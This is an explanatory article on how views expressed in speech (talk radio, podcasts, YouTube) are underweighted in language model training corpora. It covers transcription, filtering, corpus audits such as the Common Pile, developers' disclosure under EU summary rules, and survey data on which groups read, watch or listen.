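# Text, Audio and Video in Pretraining Data: Whose Views a Language Model Captures

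## How a person's views get into a language model's training data

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the start of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

Developers build a language model in stages, of which pretraining is the first and by far the largest. During pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text, called the corpus, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) puts the usual size of a corpus at 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue any text but has not been specially trained to answer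 questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, largely by using example answers and people's ratings of the model's replies.

Opinions enter training data without anyone putting them there on purpose. If a corpus holds ten complaints about a toll road for every defence of it, a base model will, other things being equal, tend to continue a sentence about the toll road with a complaint. Post-training then shifts the balance. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put American survey questions to nine models and compared the models' opinion distributions with those of groups of people. An opinion distribution is the share of a group's answers, or of a model's probability, that falls on each option. Base models and models tuned on human feedback matched different groups best, so an assistant's answers are a poor guide to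 its corpus. But post-training does not erase the effects of pretraining. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) cite an experiment by Minder and colleagues in which changes to pretraining still had effects after identical post-training, although the method also relied on a later training step.

A training mix is the set of sources in a corpus and the share of tokens each supplies. Most mixes start from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's collection of more than 300 billion web pages, and add books, encyclopedias, scientific papers, computer code and forums. In the releases that *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) covers, Wikipedia has 4.3 billion tokens, while C4, a cleaned extract of Common Crawl, has 156 billion. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a small corpus of Somali web text, for example, draws 71.07% of its material from one web corpus, 28.49% from another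 and 0.45% from Wikipedia.

These sources are mostly written, but much public argument is spoken. *RadioTalk* (Beeferman, Brannon and Roy, 2019) cites figures showing that 93% of American adults listened to broadcast radio in a given week in 2017. Radio reaches many people who post little online. Among Americans aged 50 and over, 92% listened, while only 8% of those 65 and older told pollsters that they used Twitter.

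### One opinion, two routes

Suppose two neighbours of the same age both think that their county should keep its small hospital open. One writes a blog post saying so, and the other phones a talk-radio show. Since they hold the same view, any difference in what reaches a training corpus comes from the medium each one used.

People who blog about their views or call in to talk radio are unusual, because most people who agree with them will never say so in public. A blogger can write at length without anyone's permission, while a caller has to get past the show's staff and then has very little time. Beeferman and his colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded the online streams of American talk stations from October 2018 to March 2019 and transcribed 284,000 hours of radio into 2.8 billion words. In their data, a telephone caller's average turn lasts about 19 seconds, or some 50 words at the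 corpus's overall rate of speech.

The next step is collection by a crawler, a program that follows links and copies the pages it finds. Common Crawl omits pages behind a login, which include much of social media, so it would not collect a post in a closed group. A site's owner can also refuse AI crawlers. The Swiss National AI Institute applied such refusals retroactively when it built Apertus 1.5, an open model released in July 2026. It deleted the sites' pages from crawls going back to 2013, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). If the blogger's hosting company opts out, the post is removed from such a corpus even if the blogger wanted it included. The phone call has no page for a crawler to copy unless the station puts a recording online, and even then a crawler that gathers text will find little more than a title and a description.

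Before radio speech can enter a text corpus, someone has to transcribe it, by hand or with speech recognition software, and nobody does this for all of radio. Beeferman and colleagues started from a list of 17,124 American stations, of which 1,912 had talk formats. They drew a random sample of 50 and later added 242 more, many of them in places that interested the team, such as Wisconsin and the Boston area. Calls to other stations are not in their data. The software also made mistakes. Its word error rate (wrong, missing and added words, divided by the number of words spoken) was about 13.1%. Google's commercial service had a rate of 7.1% on the same material but cost more than 40 times as much per hour. Judging by the software's confidence scores, word errors were 9.3% more frequent, in relative terms, on telephone speech than on studio speech, so callers' words were probably transcribed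 less accurately than hosts'. Beeferman and colleagues made their collection for researchers, and *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) describes another made for the same purpose. A model developer who wanted callers' words in a corpus would have to do similar work or find someone who had.

Developers then apply quality filters, the rules and classifiers that determine which documents stay. A typical rule, which appears in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), removes documents with fewer than five sentences and fewer than ten words per sentence on average. The developers of C4 also used lists of banned websites and toxic words, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Transcripts may fail a sentence count that an ordinary blog post would easily pass. Beeferman and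 colleagues print a sample record, a question about opioid deaths, that ends "what what do you think" with no closing punctuation. Software that counts sentences by their full stops will find almost none in text like this. Filtering can therefore change the share of transcripts in web text.

Finally the developer sets the weights, which fix how often the model meets each source during training. For a group of people who share a view, the whole chain is roughly a product:

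*words in training = people who hold the view × share who express it in public × words each × share open to collection × share transcribed × share kept by filters × weight*

For writing, the share transcribed is 1. The formula is a simplification because the steps interact (a bad transcript is more likely to fail a filter), but it shows where words are lost. This example uses invented rates to compare 1,000 blog posts with 1,000 calls. If the posts average 400 words, crawlers can reach 60% of them and filters keep 80% of those, 192,000 words reach the training data. If the calls average 150 words, all of them are streamed openly, 5% are transcribed and filters keep half of the transcripts, 3,750 words reach it. The blog posts contribute about fifty times as many words.

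A developer who notices this could give the transcripts ten times the weight. The callers would then count for 37,500 words, still only a fifth of the bloggers' total, and all of those words would come from the same 25 calls. Weighting only amplifies text that is already in the data, so the views of the 950 callers whom nobody transcribed would still be missing.

### Why the speech step is hard to see

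Once software has transcribed a call and a developer has mixed the transcript with other text, little distinguishes it from writing, and the usual documentation does not help tell them apart. Developers describe corpora by website, language and topic, if they describe them at all. Islam and Zaman checked 41 model releases against 24 disclosure criteria. All 41 described the stages of training, and 37 gave the size of the data. Only two met the criterion for the mix of languages, and only three met the one for domains, meaning the subjects or kinds of material covered. Developers can also disclose less over time. Meta's report on its first Llama model named the sources and gave the sampling share of each, but its reports on later Llama models give only broader descriptions or categories.

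*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores AI companies on what they make public. Of its 34 indicators on how a company builds a model, one concerns languages and one concerns domains, but none concerns whether a text began as speech, or who wrote or spoke most of the data. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), had an indicator for "data creators", which the 2025 edition no longer includes. None of the ten developers earned the point in 2023, and the researchers thought this was partly because methods for finding out who made web-scale data were immature.

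European law requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a standard form, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission has had the power to enforce this since 2 August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website run by researchers in Dublin, lists 80 such summaries. Providers tick boxes for text, image, audio and video, but the form covers the data after pre-processing. If a developer has already transcribed a podcast, a caller's spoken views would presumably count as text. The boxes may therefore not show the form in which a person first expressed a view, which is the form that matters for tracing how it reached the model. Spoken views count as audio only if the developer trains on the sound directly, as some now do. Google, Meta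 and OpenAI report audio and video among their training data, according to Kieran Maynard, who collects the summaries on a personal site.

The Commission asks for little information about people. It requests a narrative description of crawled content that covers demographic characteristics, and demographic details of the whole dataset only where they are "readily available", relevant and practicable to give. The Swiss institute's summary is among the more open ones. It names the main datasets and reports 17 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages and between 10,000 and 1 million hours of audio. The institute wrote about licences, opt-outs and toxic content in the box meant for regional or demographic details.

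Developers often cannot accurately report the demographics of the people in their data, even if they want to. *SomaliWeb v1* lists speaker demographics as "Unknown" and adds that nobody can recover them from a web crawl. Collections of recorded speech are only somewhat better documented. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) cites a survey of 66 open speech corpora, more than a third of which lacked the speakers' gender. For each stretch of talk, RadioTalk includes the station, its city, the show, whether the speaker was in a studio or on the telephone, and a gender that software guessed from the voice, but not the caller's age, education or politics.

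Researchers can keep better records of speakers when they recruit them. *VAANI* (2026), a collection of speech from across India, records the gender, age, education and economic status of its 158,441 speakers. These records show that 61.21% of the speakers are between 20 and 30 years old and 0.15% are over 70. A corpus scraped from the web might be just as skewed, but its makers would have no way to tell because they lack these records.

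### Producers and audiences

Adding talk radio transcripts to a corpus adds mostly the views of hosts, reporters and guests. Listeners' views are included only if they speak on air. Telephone voices account for 10.0% of the speaker turns in RadioTalk. Calls supplied 44.2% of the speech on *Coast to Coast AM*, but 11.1% on Sean Hannity's show and 6.4% on Rush Limbaugh's.

A transcript doesn't show how many people heard a broadcast or what they thought of it. An hour of talk comes to about 10,000 words whatever the size of the audience, and some listeners disagree with the host or tune in for other reasons. Syndication could provide a rough measure of reach, because a corpus that kept every airing would repeat popular shows. *Coast to Coast AM*, for example, aired on 48 of the stations that Beeferman and colleagues recorded. But developers commonly delete duplicates, which removes even this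 weak signal.

Callers are the exception, because they are usually listeners as well. Their views are some evidence of what an audience thinks, though they are only the listeners who chose to call and whom the staff put on air. By the software's estimate, women account for 32.6% of telephone turns and 27.3% of studio turns, so callers are slightly more balanced by gender than hosts but still about two-thirds male. Researchers who want to know what a whole audience thinks have to survey it. For example, the Pew Research Center's study of religious radio in the United States combined broadcast transcripts with a nationally representative survey.

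All of this holds for writing too. A newspaper column records the columnist.

### Three questions to keep apart

The representation ratio divides a group's share of the corpus by its share of the population, so a ratio below 1 means the group is underweighted. If people over 65 were 18% of adults and produced 6% of the tokens, their ratio would be one third. In principle, counting each group's tokens would give its ratio, but the authorship information needed to do this is missing. Stoltz and colleagues report that the text in Common Crawl comes disproportionately from younger men, which makes ratios well below 1 likely for older women. This does not establish that the absence of speech is the cause, since older women may also write less on the open web or write where crawlers cannot go.

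To find out whether transcripts change the opinions a model expresses, researchers have to train models with and without them and compare the answers, because counting transcripts can't show their effect. Severe underweighting of transcripts might make little difference, since the caller's view of the hospital may already be in the corpus through a neighbour's blog post or a local paper's account of a public meeting. But adding a lot of talk radio could also move a model's answers a long way towards the hosts' views and leave the callers' views about as scarce as before.

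No count or experiment can settle what the mix of training data should represent. A developer might aim to represent the population in proportion to its numbers, the people who will use the model, or the range of arguments regardless of how many people make them. Santurkar and colleagues, whose method measures how closely a model matches the American public, caution that an exact match may not be desirable. Suppose most residents of the county would let the hospital close but have never said so anywhere. A corpus that accurately reflects what people published would then give a wrong picture of what the county thinks, and the developer has to decide whether the model should reflect the published views or the views residents hold.

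## Counting the speech in a training corpus

To check whether a corpus underrepresents views that people express in speech, an auditor first has to find the speech in it. If the corpus is divided into named sources, the auditor can add up the ones that contain transcripts. In text scraped from the web, transcripts are unlabelled and mixed in with other pages, but a classifier can estimate their share. Most commercial developers don't release their corpora, so outsiders have to rely on whatever those developers disclose.

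### Adding up the sources

A list of a corpus's sources gives only a minimum count of the speech in it. Islam and Zaman report that the training data for Meta's first Llama model was 67% Common Crawl, 15% C4, 4.5% each of GitHub, Wikipedia and books, 2.5% scientific papers and 2% Stack Exchange. None of these sources is a collection of speech, so counting by source gives zero. The true figure is almost certainly higher, because 82% of the corpus is web text and people post transcripts of interviews, speeches and podcasts on the web.

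Some speech also enters a corpus as writing. If a reporter talks to a nurse for an hour and prints a 900-word article with four quotations, the source list will count the article as news, though the nurse gave those views aloud and the reporter chose which ones to keep. Audiobooks have the opposite problem, since the actor is speaking words that someone wrote. An auditor therefore has to decide what counts as speech. The most workable rule is probably to count transcripts and official records of debate, report the two separately, and accept that nobody can count the quotations in ordinary articles.

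### The Common Pile's YouTube transcripts

The Common Pile is an unusually well-documented corpus of eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), who describe it in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collected it to test whether developers could train a good model without unlicensed text. One source is YouTube, where uploaders can choose a Creative Commons licence that lets others reuse a video if they give credit.

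People also upload other people's videos under licences they have no right to grant, which the researchers call licence laundering. They therefore rejected an existing collection, YouTube Commons, and picked more than 2,000 channels by hand, looking for original, openly licensed videos with speech. They retrieved over 1.1 million videos, totalling more than 470,000 hours, and transcribed them with Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI. Concern about licences also led them to remove material from fan-made wikis that seemed to be copied, including collections of transcripts, so the corpus lost some speech.

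Hours have to become tokens before anyone can compare them with the rest of a corpus. At 9,000 words an hour, or 150 a minute, and 0.75 words a token, the sum is:

*470,000 hours × 9,000 words an hour = 4.23 billion words*

*4.23 billion words ÷ 0.75 words a token = 5.64 billion tokens*

Both rates are rough figures for English. The result would be 6.2 billion tokens at the rate of MIT's talk radio transcripts, which is nearly 9,900 words an hour. Videos with music or long silences would yield fewer tokens.

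Kandpal and colleagues list 21.5 gigabytes of transcripts before filtering. Their token counts work out to four bytes per token for every source, so the unfiltered transcripts contain about 5.4 billion tokens, and the estimate from hours is only about 5% too high. Filtering cut the transcripts to 18.6 gigabytes, or 4.7 billion tokens.

Those 4.7 billion tokens are 0.470% of the mix on which the team trained its Comma models. Shares measured at other stages are equally correct, so anyone who quotes one should say which stage it describes. By size, the YouTube transcripts make up 0.28% of the raw collection, which is mostly computer code, and 1.0% of the filtered text, from which most of the code was removed. Their share falls again in the training mix because the team repeated many other sources up to six times but used the transcripts once. Had it used them six times, they would have supplied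 about 2.7% of the tokens.

The Common Pile also has speech from sources other than YouTube, and some text that could be mistaken for speech. The figures below are for the Comma training mix.

| Source | Filtered size (GB) | Passes | Tokens (billions) | Share of mix | Speech in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 18.6 | 1 | 4.7 | 0.470% | Software transcripts |
| UK Hansard | 9.6 | 6 | 14.4 | 1.441% | Parliamentary debates, with some written answers and statements |
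| US Government Publishing Office | 36.1 | 0.25 | 2.3 | 0.230% | Congressional hearings, among many written documents |
| Common Crawl (licensed pages) | 58.1 | 6 | 87.1 | 8.716% | Unknown |
| News | 0.25 | 6 | 0.38 | 0.038% | Quotations and interviews |
| Ubuntu chat logs | 5.3 | 6 | 7.9 | 0.791% | None, since people typed them |

YouTube and Hansard, the official record of the UK's legislatures, together make up 1.9% of the mix. The filtered YouTube text is nearly twice the size of Hansard, but training makes six passes over Hansard and only one over YouTube, so Hansard supplies three times as many tokens. About three quarters of the text that an auditor could confidently label as speech therefore comes from a record of politicians, some of which was originally written.

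Comma's training ended with a phase on sources the team considered high in quality, which included neither YouTube nor Hansard. This phase made up just under 4% of the training, so it lowers YouTube's share only slightly, to about 0.45%. The last text the model trained on therefore had no labelled speech except whatever web pages and news articles contained.

### Why licensed channels are not a sample of speakers

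Each step in collecting these five billion tokens of speech favoured certain people, so they may not be a broad cross-section of the public. A speaker had to post videos, and the channel had to choose an open licence, which is presumably more common among universities, public bodies and free-culture enthusiasts than among people who make a living from their videos. The researchers then had to find the channel and judge that it consistently released original work. Later they filtered out text that was not in English.

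The collection includes lectures, tutorials, reviews, video essays, speeches and vlogs. The videos average about 25 minutes, and the channels average about 235 hours each. Someone who has posted only a couple of short clips would be unlikely to be included. Because the team chose whole channels, the 470,000 hours come from roughly 2,000 independent choices rather than a million. More videos from the same channels would add tokens but few new speakers.

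The Common Pile's makers wanted text they could legally share, so none of this is a fault in the dataset. It matters only if someone treats the transcripts as representative of people who talk more than they write. To support that use, the researchers would have needed to sample from a list of all the relevant speakers or videos, with a known chance of picking each one.

*YODAS* (Li, Takamichi and colleagues, 2024) used a less selective search to build a larger collection, with over 500,000 hours of openly licensed YouTube audio in more than 100 languages, mainly for training speech recognition. The software took search terms from Wikipedia in many languages, giving priority to the less prominent ones, and searched YouTube for licensed videos with subtitles. Because the search kept returning the same popular videos, the software also collected the other videos on each channel it found. This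 brings in more obscure speakers, but the licence still excludes most of YouTube, and a search based on encyclopedia topics may miss people talking about their own lives.

YODAS also shows why hours of video are a poor measure of text. Uploaders supplied subtitles for 86,400 hours, YouTube's software generated them for another 335,845, and 144,174 hours have none, mostly because Li and colleagues could not tell which language was spoken. At the English rates used above, the subtitled hours would yield about 5 billion tokens. But those rates do not apply to other languages, and they found some subtitles that described the scene, or noted laughter and music, instead of transcribing the speech. An auditor with access to the subtitle files should count the words in them directly.

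Companies have had far more audio than this for years. Li and colleagues list 680,000 hours of training audio for Whisper and 12 million for USM, a Google speech model. The USM audio is in some 300 languages and only partly transcribed, but the same number of hours of transcribed English speech would make 144 billion tokens. A company that trains a speech recogniser on audio may not have used the words to train a language model.

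### Finding transcripts with a classifier

Web text needs a different method. Researchers use a format classifier, a program that sorts pages by kind of document, such as news article, product page or transcript. To build one, they label thousands of pages, often with the help of a large language model, and train a small model to reproduce the labels. They then run the small model over the whole corpus and add up the tokens in each class. WebOrganizer, one such tool, puts about 2.5% of web text in its class for transcripts and interviews, which would imply roughly 2% of the first Llama corpus if its web pages were similar.

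Classifiers detect transcripts by features such as speakers' names at the start of lines, timestamps, filler words and notes of applause, but transcripts often lack these. Automatic YouTube subtitles come in fragments a few words long. Li and colleagues print one that reads "community and you're spending your money", with no speaker's name or punctuation. Whisper produces punctuated sentences, so its transcript of a single lecturer can look much like an essay. A podcast that an editor or a language model has tidied into an article may have none of these features left. Classifiers also mistake written texts such as plays and chat logs for speech, because these texts have speakers' names and short turns.

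Because transcripts are rare, even a good classifier can badly miscount them. Suppose a corpus of 100,000 pages contains 500 transcripts. If the classifier finds 400 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other pages, or 995, it flags 1,395 pages in total. That is nearly three times the true number of transcripts, and most of the flagged pages are not transcripts.

An auditor can correct this by reading a random sample of flagged pages and another of unflagged ones:

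*true share = flagged share × fraction of flagged pages that are transcripts + unflagged share × fraction of unflagged pages that are transcripts*

In the example, 29% of the flagged pages are transcripts, which contributes 0.4 percentage points. About one in a thousand unflagged pages is also a transcript, which adds another 0.1 and brings the total to the correct 0.5%. The rate among unflagged pages takes more reading to estimate, because an auditor who reads 1,000 of them can expect to find about one transcript but could easily find none or three.

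An audit of training data should measure transcripts by their share of tokens rather than pages, since the model learns from tokens. The openly licensed web pages that Kandpal and colleagues extracted from Common Crawl average about 850 words, while a 25-minute video at 150 words a minute has about 3,800. If transcripts on the web are similarly long, their share of tokens will be several times their share of pages.

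### What developers disclose

Outsiders can count the speech in a training corpus only when they have the data. Of the 41 model releases in Islam and Zaman's audit of October 2026, 14 were open-source and described their data well enough for others to obtain it. The other 27 provided the model's weights, but none described its data that well. On average, the open-source releases met 16 of the audit's 24 criteria, and the others met about five.

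Newer models were usually not better documented than their predecessors. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases from the same families, and the documentation score fell in 11 pairs, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Most of the models they chose had technical reports, so disclosure across the industry is probably worse. A low score shows that the documents lacked the required detail, but not that the developer did anything wrong.

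Better scores would not necessarily make speech easier to count. Developers can meet the criterion on domains by giving the shares of news, social media, code and so on, and the criterion on size by giving a total for each modality, with transcripts counted as text. Meta described the data for Llama 3.1 as 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Podcast transcripts could be in the first group or the last, and readers cannot tell how many there are.

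The European Commission has providers report their hours of audio and video separately on its form for public summaries, each as less than 10,000, between 10,000 and 1 million, or more than 1 million. The sound in a video counts as video, and the examples of audio include music as well as radio shows and podcasts. At the rates used above, the middle band runs from 120 million to 12 billion tokens of speech. The Commission states that providers don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources.

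Two other parts of the form could reveal transcripts. Providers must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of their public data in a modality, but a transcript collection would fall well below that if its share of the text were the same as that of transcripts in the Common Pile. Providers must also list the top 10% of the web domains they crawled, by amount of content, though small companies can give a shorter list. A video site or podcast host on that list would be a strong clue that the data includes transcripts. But the AI Accountability Lab reviewed the summaries available in August 2026 and found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). It gave most of the summaries a C for transparency.

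OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published any summaries in March 2026, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press. All three have since published some, though the AI Accountability Lab could not find summaries for 46 models, several of them Google's, that it believes require one.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is direct evidence that a leading developer trains on transcripts. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than 1 million hours each of audio and video. It describes the audio as conversational, narrated, instructional and informational, "represented in part through transcripts", and the video as represented partly through transcripts, captions or metadata. OpenAI evidently ticks the audio and video boxes for material that reached the model at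 least partly as text, so the boxes are a poor basis for comparing OpenAI with a developer that counts transcripts as text.

We can't calculate the share of speech from these figures. Two million hours of continuous speech would make 24 billion tokens, or 0.24% of 10 trillion, but the two million hours and the 10 trillion tokens are both minimums. Ten times the audio with the same text would make the share about 2.4%, while four times the text with the same audio would make it 0.06%. Some of the video may also have contributed only a caption. OpenAI doesn't name YouTube or any podcast service. In describing the sites it crawled, it mentions research repositories, government resources, document-sharing services and community sites, but not video platforms.

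The Swiss National AI Institute names its main speech datasets for Apertus 1.5. They include GigaSpeech, which has about 10,000 hours of English from audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube, and a dataset of speeches from the European Parliament. Libriheavy consists of tens of thousands of hours of audiobooks, and volunteers recorded Common Voice mostly by reading sentences aloud. The institute reports at most 1 million hours of audio. The words in it would come to no more than 12 billion tokens, or 0.07% of the 17 trillion tokens of text. Audio could make up a much larger share of the actual training, because a model that trains on sound also has to process tokens for the sound itself. But much of this audio is people reading aloud what somebody else wrote, so it doesn't add the speakers' own opinions to the training data.

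## Estimating which groups a text-heavy corpus underweights

An auditor who finds that a corpus is 2% speech still has to estimate whose views it lacks. Little is known about who wrote the text, so the auditor has to estimate each group's share from surveys of how groups use text, sound and video, and from data on who speaks in recordings. Most of this evidence is about news audiences, and few people who follow the news publish opinions about it. The estimates can suggest which groups a corpus probably underweights and how much the answer depends on each assumption, but they don't measure any group's actual share.

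### Working out the ratio

Written as a formula, a group's representation ratio is:

*representation ratio = (group's tokens ÷ all tokens) ÷ (group's members ÷ whole population)*

The population could be a country's adults, everyone who speaks a language or the people who use the model. The auditor has to pick one, because the same corpus gives different ratios for each.

Take two groups, A and B, with equal numbers of people. Each group produces 100 million words of public opinion, but A writes 80% of its words and speaks the rest, while B writes only 30%. A developer collects everything that either group writes and transcribes 5% of what they say. Leaving filters aside, the sums are:

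*words from A = 80 million + 5% of 20 million = 81 million*

*words from B = 30 million + 5% of 70 million = 33.5 million*

*B's share of the corpus = 33.5 ÷ 114.5 = 29.3%*

*B's ratio = 29.3% ÷ 50% = 0.59*

B makes up half the population and says as much as A, yet the corpus has well under half as many words from B as from A. More transcription narrows the gap, but slowly at first:

| Speech transcribed | Words from A (millions) | Words from B (millions) | B's share of corpus | B's ratio |
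|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 30 | 27.3% | 0.55 |
| 5% | 81 | 33.5 | 29.3% | 0.59 |
| 50% | 90 | 65 | 41.9% | 0.84 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 50.0% | 1.00 |

Reaching even five per cent would take a great deal of work. The 1,912 talk stations on the MIT radio team's list would have broadcast about 8.4 million hours in the project's six months, and the team transcribed 284,000 of them, or 3.4%. The team's share of distinct speech was higher, because stations often carry the same syndicated shows. But the project was set up to collect radio, and a developer who only gathers transcripts already on the web would presumably get less.

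Someone who phones a radio station may also comment under newspaper articles, so B's written share could be higher than the 30% assumed in the example. If B writes 60% of its words, its ratio is 0.87 with only 5% of speech transcribed. That is slightly better than the 0.84 it gets when it writes 30% and half of all speech is transcribed. An auditor who misjudges how much a group writes can therefore make a bigger error than one who misjudges the amount of transcription by a factor of ten.

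There is some evidence that the audiences overlap. *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, covers 48 markets. It found that people who get news from individual online creators also use more traditional media than the average respondent. The fans of video commentators therefore include people who also read. But people who read a newspaper's website don't necessarily write on it, and ordinary people may be writing less. The report quotes the Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch on how most people have gradually stopped taking an active part in social media. Much of what they still post is behind a login, where crawlers can't reach it.

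### Who watches, who listens and who reads

Groups differ in the media they prefer, at least as audiences. Pew Research Center's *More Americans prefer to watch the news than read or listen* reports an August 2025 survey of 5,153 American adults, in which 44% preferred to watch the news, 37% to read it and 19% to listen to it, almost the same as in 2018. Among people aged 65 and over, 57% preferred watching and 28% reading, while among those under 30, 45% preferred reading and 31% watching.

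These figures suggest that text underweights older people, a group whose opinions several language models match poorly. International figures seem to suggest that it underweights younger people instead. In a 2025 Reuters Institute survey covering many countries, 55% of people preferred to read online news, 31% to watch it and 15% to listen to it, according to the ABU, an association of Asian and Pacific broadcasters. The Reuters Institute has also found that young people are more likely than older groups to prefer watching or listening.

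Most of the disagreement over reading and watching comes from television. Of the Americans who prefer to watch the news, Pew Research Center found that 62% would rather do so on television and only 34% on a digital device, while 80% of those who prefer reading favour digital devices, as do 52% of those who prefer listening. Multiplying these through gives the people who favour digital devices:

*watch: 44% × 34% = 15% of adults*

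*read: 37% × 80% = 30% of adults*

*listen: 19% × 52% = 10% of adults*

Among these Americans, about 54% are readers, 27% are watchers and 18% are listeners, which is close to the international result. The match is partly luck, since the samples are so different. Television probably also explains much of the age difference, because older Americans watch so much of it, but checking this would require data that split each age group by device, which these tables do not.

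An auditor therefore has to examine each medium separately. The table below uses Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026) and *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026), which draw on the same August 2026 survey of 5,166 adults. The first four rows give the percentage of each group who get news from the source often or sometimes, and the last two give the percentage who do so regularly. Because the questions differ, the figures can safely be compared only within a row.

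| Source of news | Under 30 | 65 and over | High school or less | College degree | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 46 | 84 | 69 | 56 | 70 | 61 | 63 |
| Radio | 28 | 46 | 46 | 41 | 42 | 39 | 45 |
| Podcasts | 37 | 22 | 26 | 39 | 32 | 31 | 31 |
| News websites or apps | 59 | 61 | 56 | 76 | 62 | 58 | 68 |
| YouTube | 39 | 26 | 36 | 32 | 47 | 42 | 27 |
| TikTok | 39 | 4 | 25 | 13 | 32 | 35 | 14 |

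Different groups use different kinds of audio and video. People aged 65 and over are 1.8 times as likely as people under 30 to get news from television, but 0.6 times as likely to get it from podcasts and a tenth as likely to get it from TikTok. Television and TikTok both attract people without a degree, but of very different ages. Use of YouTube for news varies little with education, but it is much higher among Black and Hispanic adults than among White adults, and highest among Asian adults, at 53%.

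Podcasts are a poor way to add the views of older people or people with less schooling. Coleman (2025), in *Podcasts and News Fact Sheet*, reports that 67% of Americans under 30 had listened to a podcast in the past year, against 33% of those 65 and over. Men are more likely than women to get news from podcasts (35% and 28%), and college graduates are more likely to do so than people with a high school education or less (38% and 27%). Stoltz and colleagues describe web text as coming disproportionately from younger men, so podcast transcripts may well add more material from groups that a corpus already overrepresents.

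The clearest sign that text favours the educated is which news platforms people say they prefer. In the 2026 survey, Pew Research Center found that 32% of graduates prefer news websites and apps to every other platform, compared with 13% of people with a high school education or less. For television, the figures are 18% and 37%. Black adults are also more likely than White, Hispanic or Asian adults to prefer television (38%, compared with 29%, 26% and 19%). Web pages make up most of a typical training corpus, and graduates are their keenest readers. Graduates probably also write most of the web's text, but these surveys don't measure that.

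Republicans and Democrats get news from each medium at similar rates. In the same survey, 64% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats got news from television at least sometimes, and for podcasts the figures were 34% and 31%. A corpus with too little speech would therefore not obviously underrepresent either party's supporters. Supporters of the two parties differ in which outlets they choose, so the political effect of adding broadcasts would depend heavily on which stations and shows a developer picked.

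### When schooling looks like modality

Older Americans are less likely to have a degree than younger ones and more likely to watch television, so it is hard to tell whether a difference between viewers and readers comes from medium, age or education. In an invented example, 70 of 100 people who prefer television have no degree, compared with 40 of 100 who prefer reading. Every graduate publishes 400 words on the web and everyone else publishes 100, regardless of which medium they prefer.

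*television: 70 × 100 + 30 × 400 = 19,000 words*

*reading: 40 × 100 + 60 × 400 = 28,000 words*

People who prefer television are half the population and supply 40% of the words, a ratio of 0.81. This gap comes from schooling and not from the preference itself, since a graduate who prefers television publishes exactly as much as one who prefers reading. People without degrees are 55% of this population and supply 23% of the words, a ratio of 0.43.

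An auditor who only wants to know which groups are missing can ignore the cause, because television viewers are underrepresented in the text either way. The cause matters to a developer deciding how to correct the gap. Adding television transcripts would make sense if people without degrees were expressing their views on television instead of in writing. If they express fewer views in every medium, the transcripts will mostly add the views of presenters, who usually have degrees.

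To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare people of the same age and schooling who use different media. The published Pew tables don't allow this comparison because they break the answers down by only one trait at a time. Ethnicity causes the same difficulty. In a study of outlets whose regular audiences are mostly Hispanic, Pew Research Center noted that 20% of Hispanic adults in the United States have a college degree, compared with 36% of all adults. A difference between those audiences and others could therefore come from language, schooling or something about the outlets themselves.

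### Who speaks on podcasts and news channels

The surveys describe audiences rather than the people speaking in the transcripts. The best data on those speakers comes from a nearly complete collection of podcasts. In *Mapping the Podcast Ecosystem with the Structured Podcast Research Corpus*, Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2024) tried to collect every English-language episode released through public feeds in May and June 2020. They downloaded 1.3 million episodes from 247,000 shows and transcribed them with Whisper. After discarding failures, they had 1.1 million transcripts containing 6.6 billion words.

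At 0.75 words a token, that is 8.8 billion tokens from two months of podcasts, nearly twice what the Common Pile has from YouTube. So there is plenty of English speech to add. (This collection is open only to researchers, and podcasters can ask to have their shows removed, but a company could build its own.)

Religion is the largest podcast category, and the vast majority of its episodes are recordings of Christian sermons. In a random sample of 370,000 episodes, software that separates voices found one speaker in 37% and two in 39%. Someone who adds podcasts to capture everyday conversation will therefore get a good deal of preaching and other monologue. Sermons could be useful if the rest of the corpus has few of them, but they give the preacher's views rather than the congregation's.

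A developer who wanted only public affairs could keep just the news category but would lose a lot of opinion from other categories. By the end of June 2020, a month after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis, hosts or guests on 21% of all shows had mentioned Floyd by name. At the peak, about a fifth of sports episodes mentioned him.

Litterer and colleagues could say little about who was speaking. Their software identified a host or guest by name in 49% of episodes, and a name doesn't establish a person's age, education or politics. Some of the named people appeared repeatedly. The writer Matt Ridley, for example, was a guest on 21 episodes in two months. The average episode has about 6,000 words, so if Ridley did half the talking, he contributed some 63,000 words, about as many as a short book.

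Even a collection this large leaves out Joe Rogan's show, one of the most popular podcasts, because Spotify had exclusive rights to it. It also leaves out podcasts that appear only as video on YouTube.

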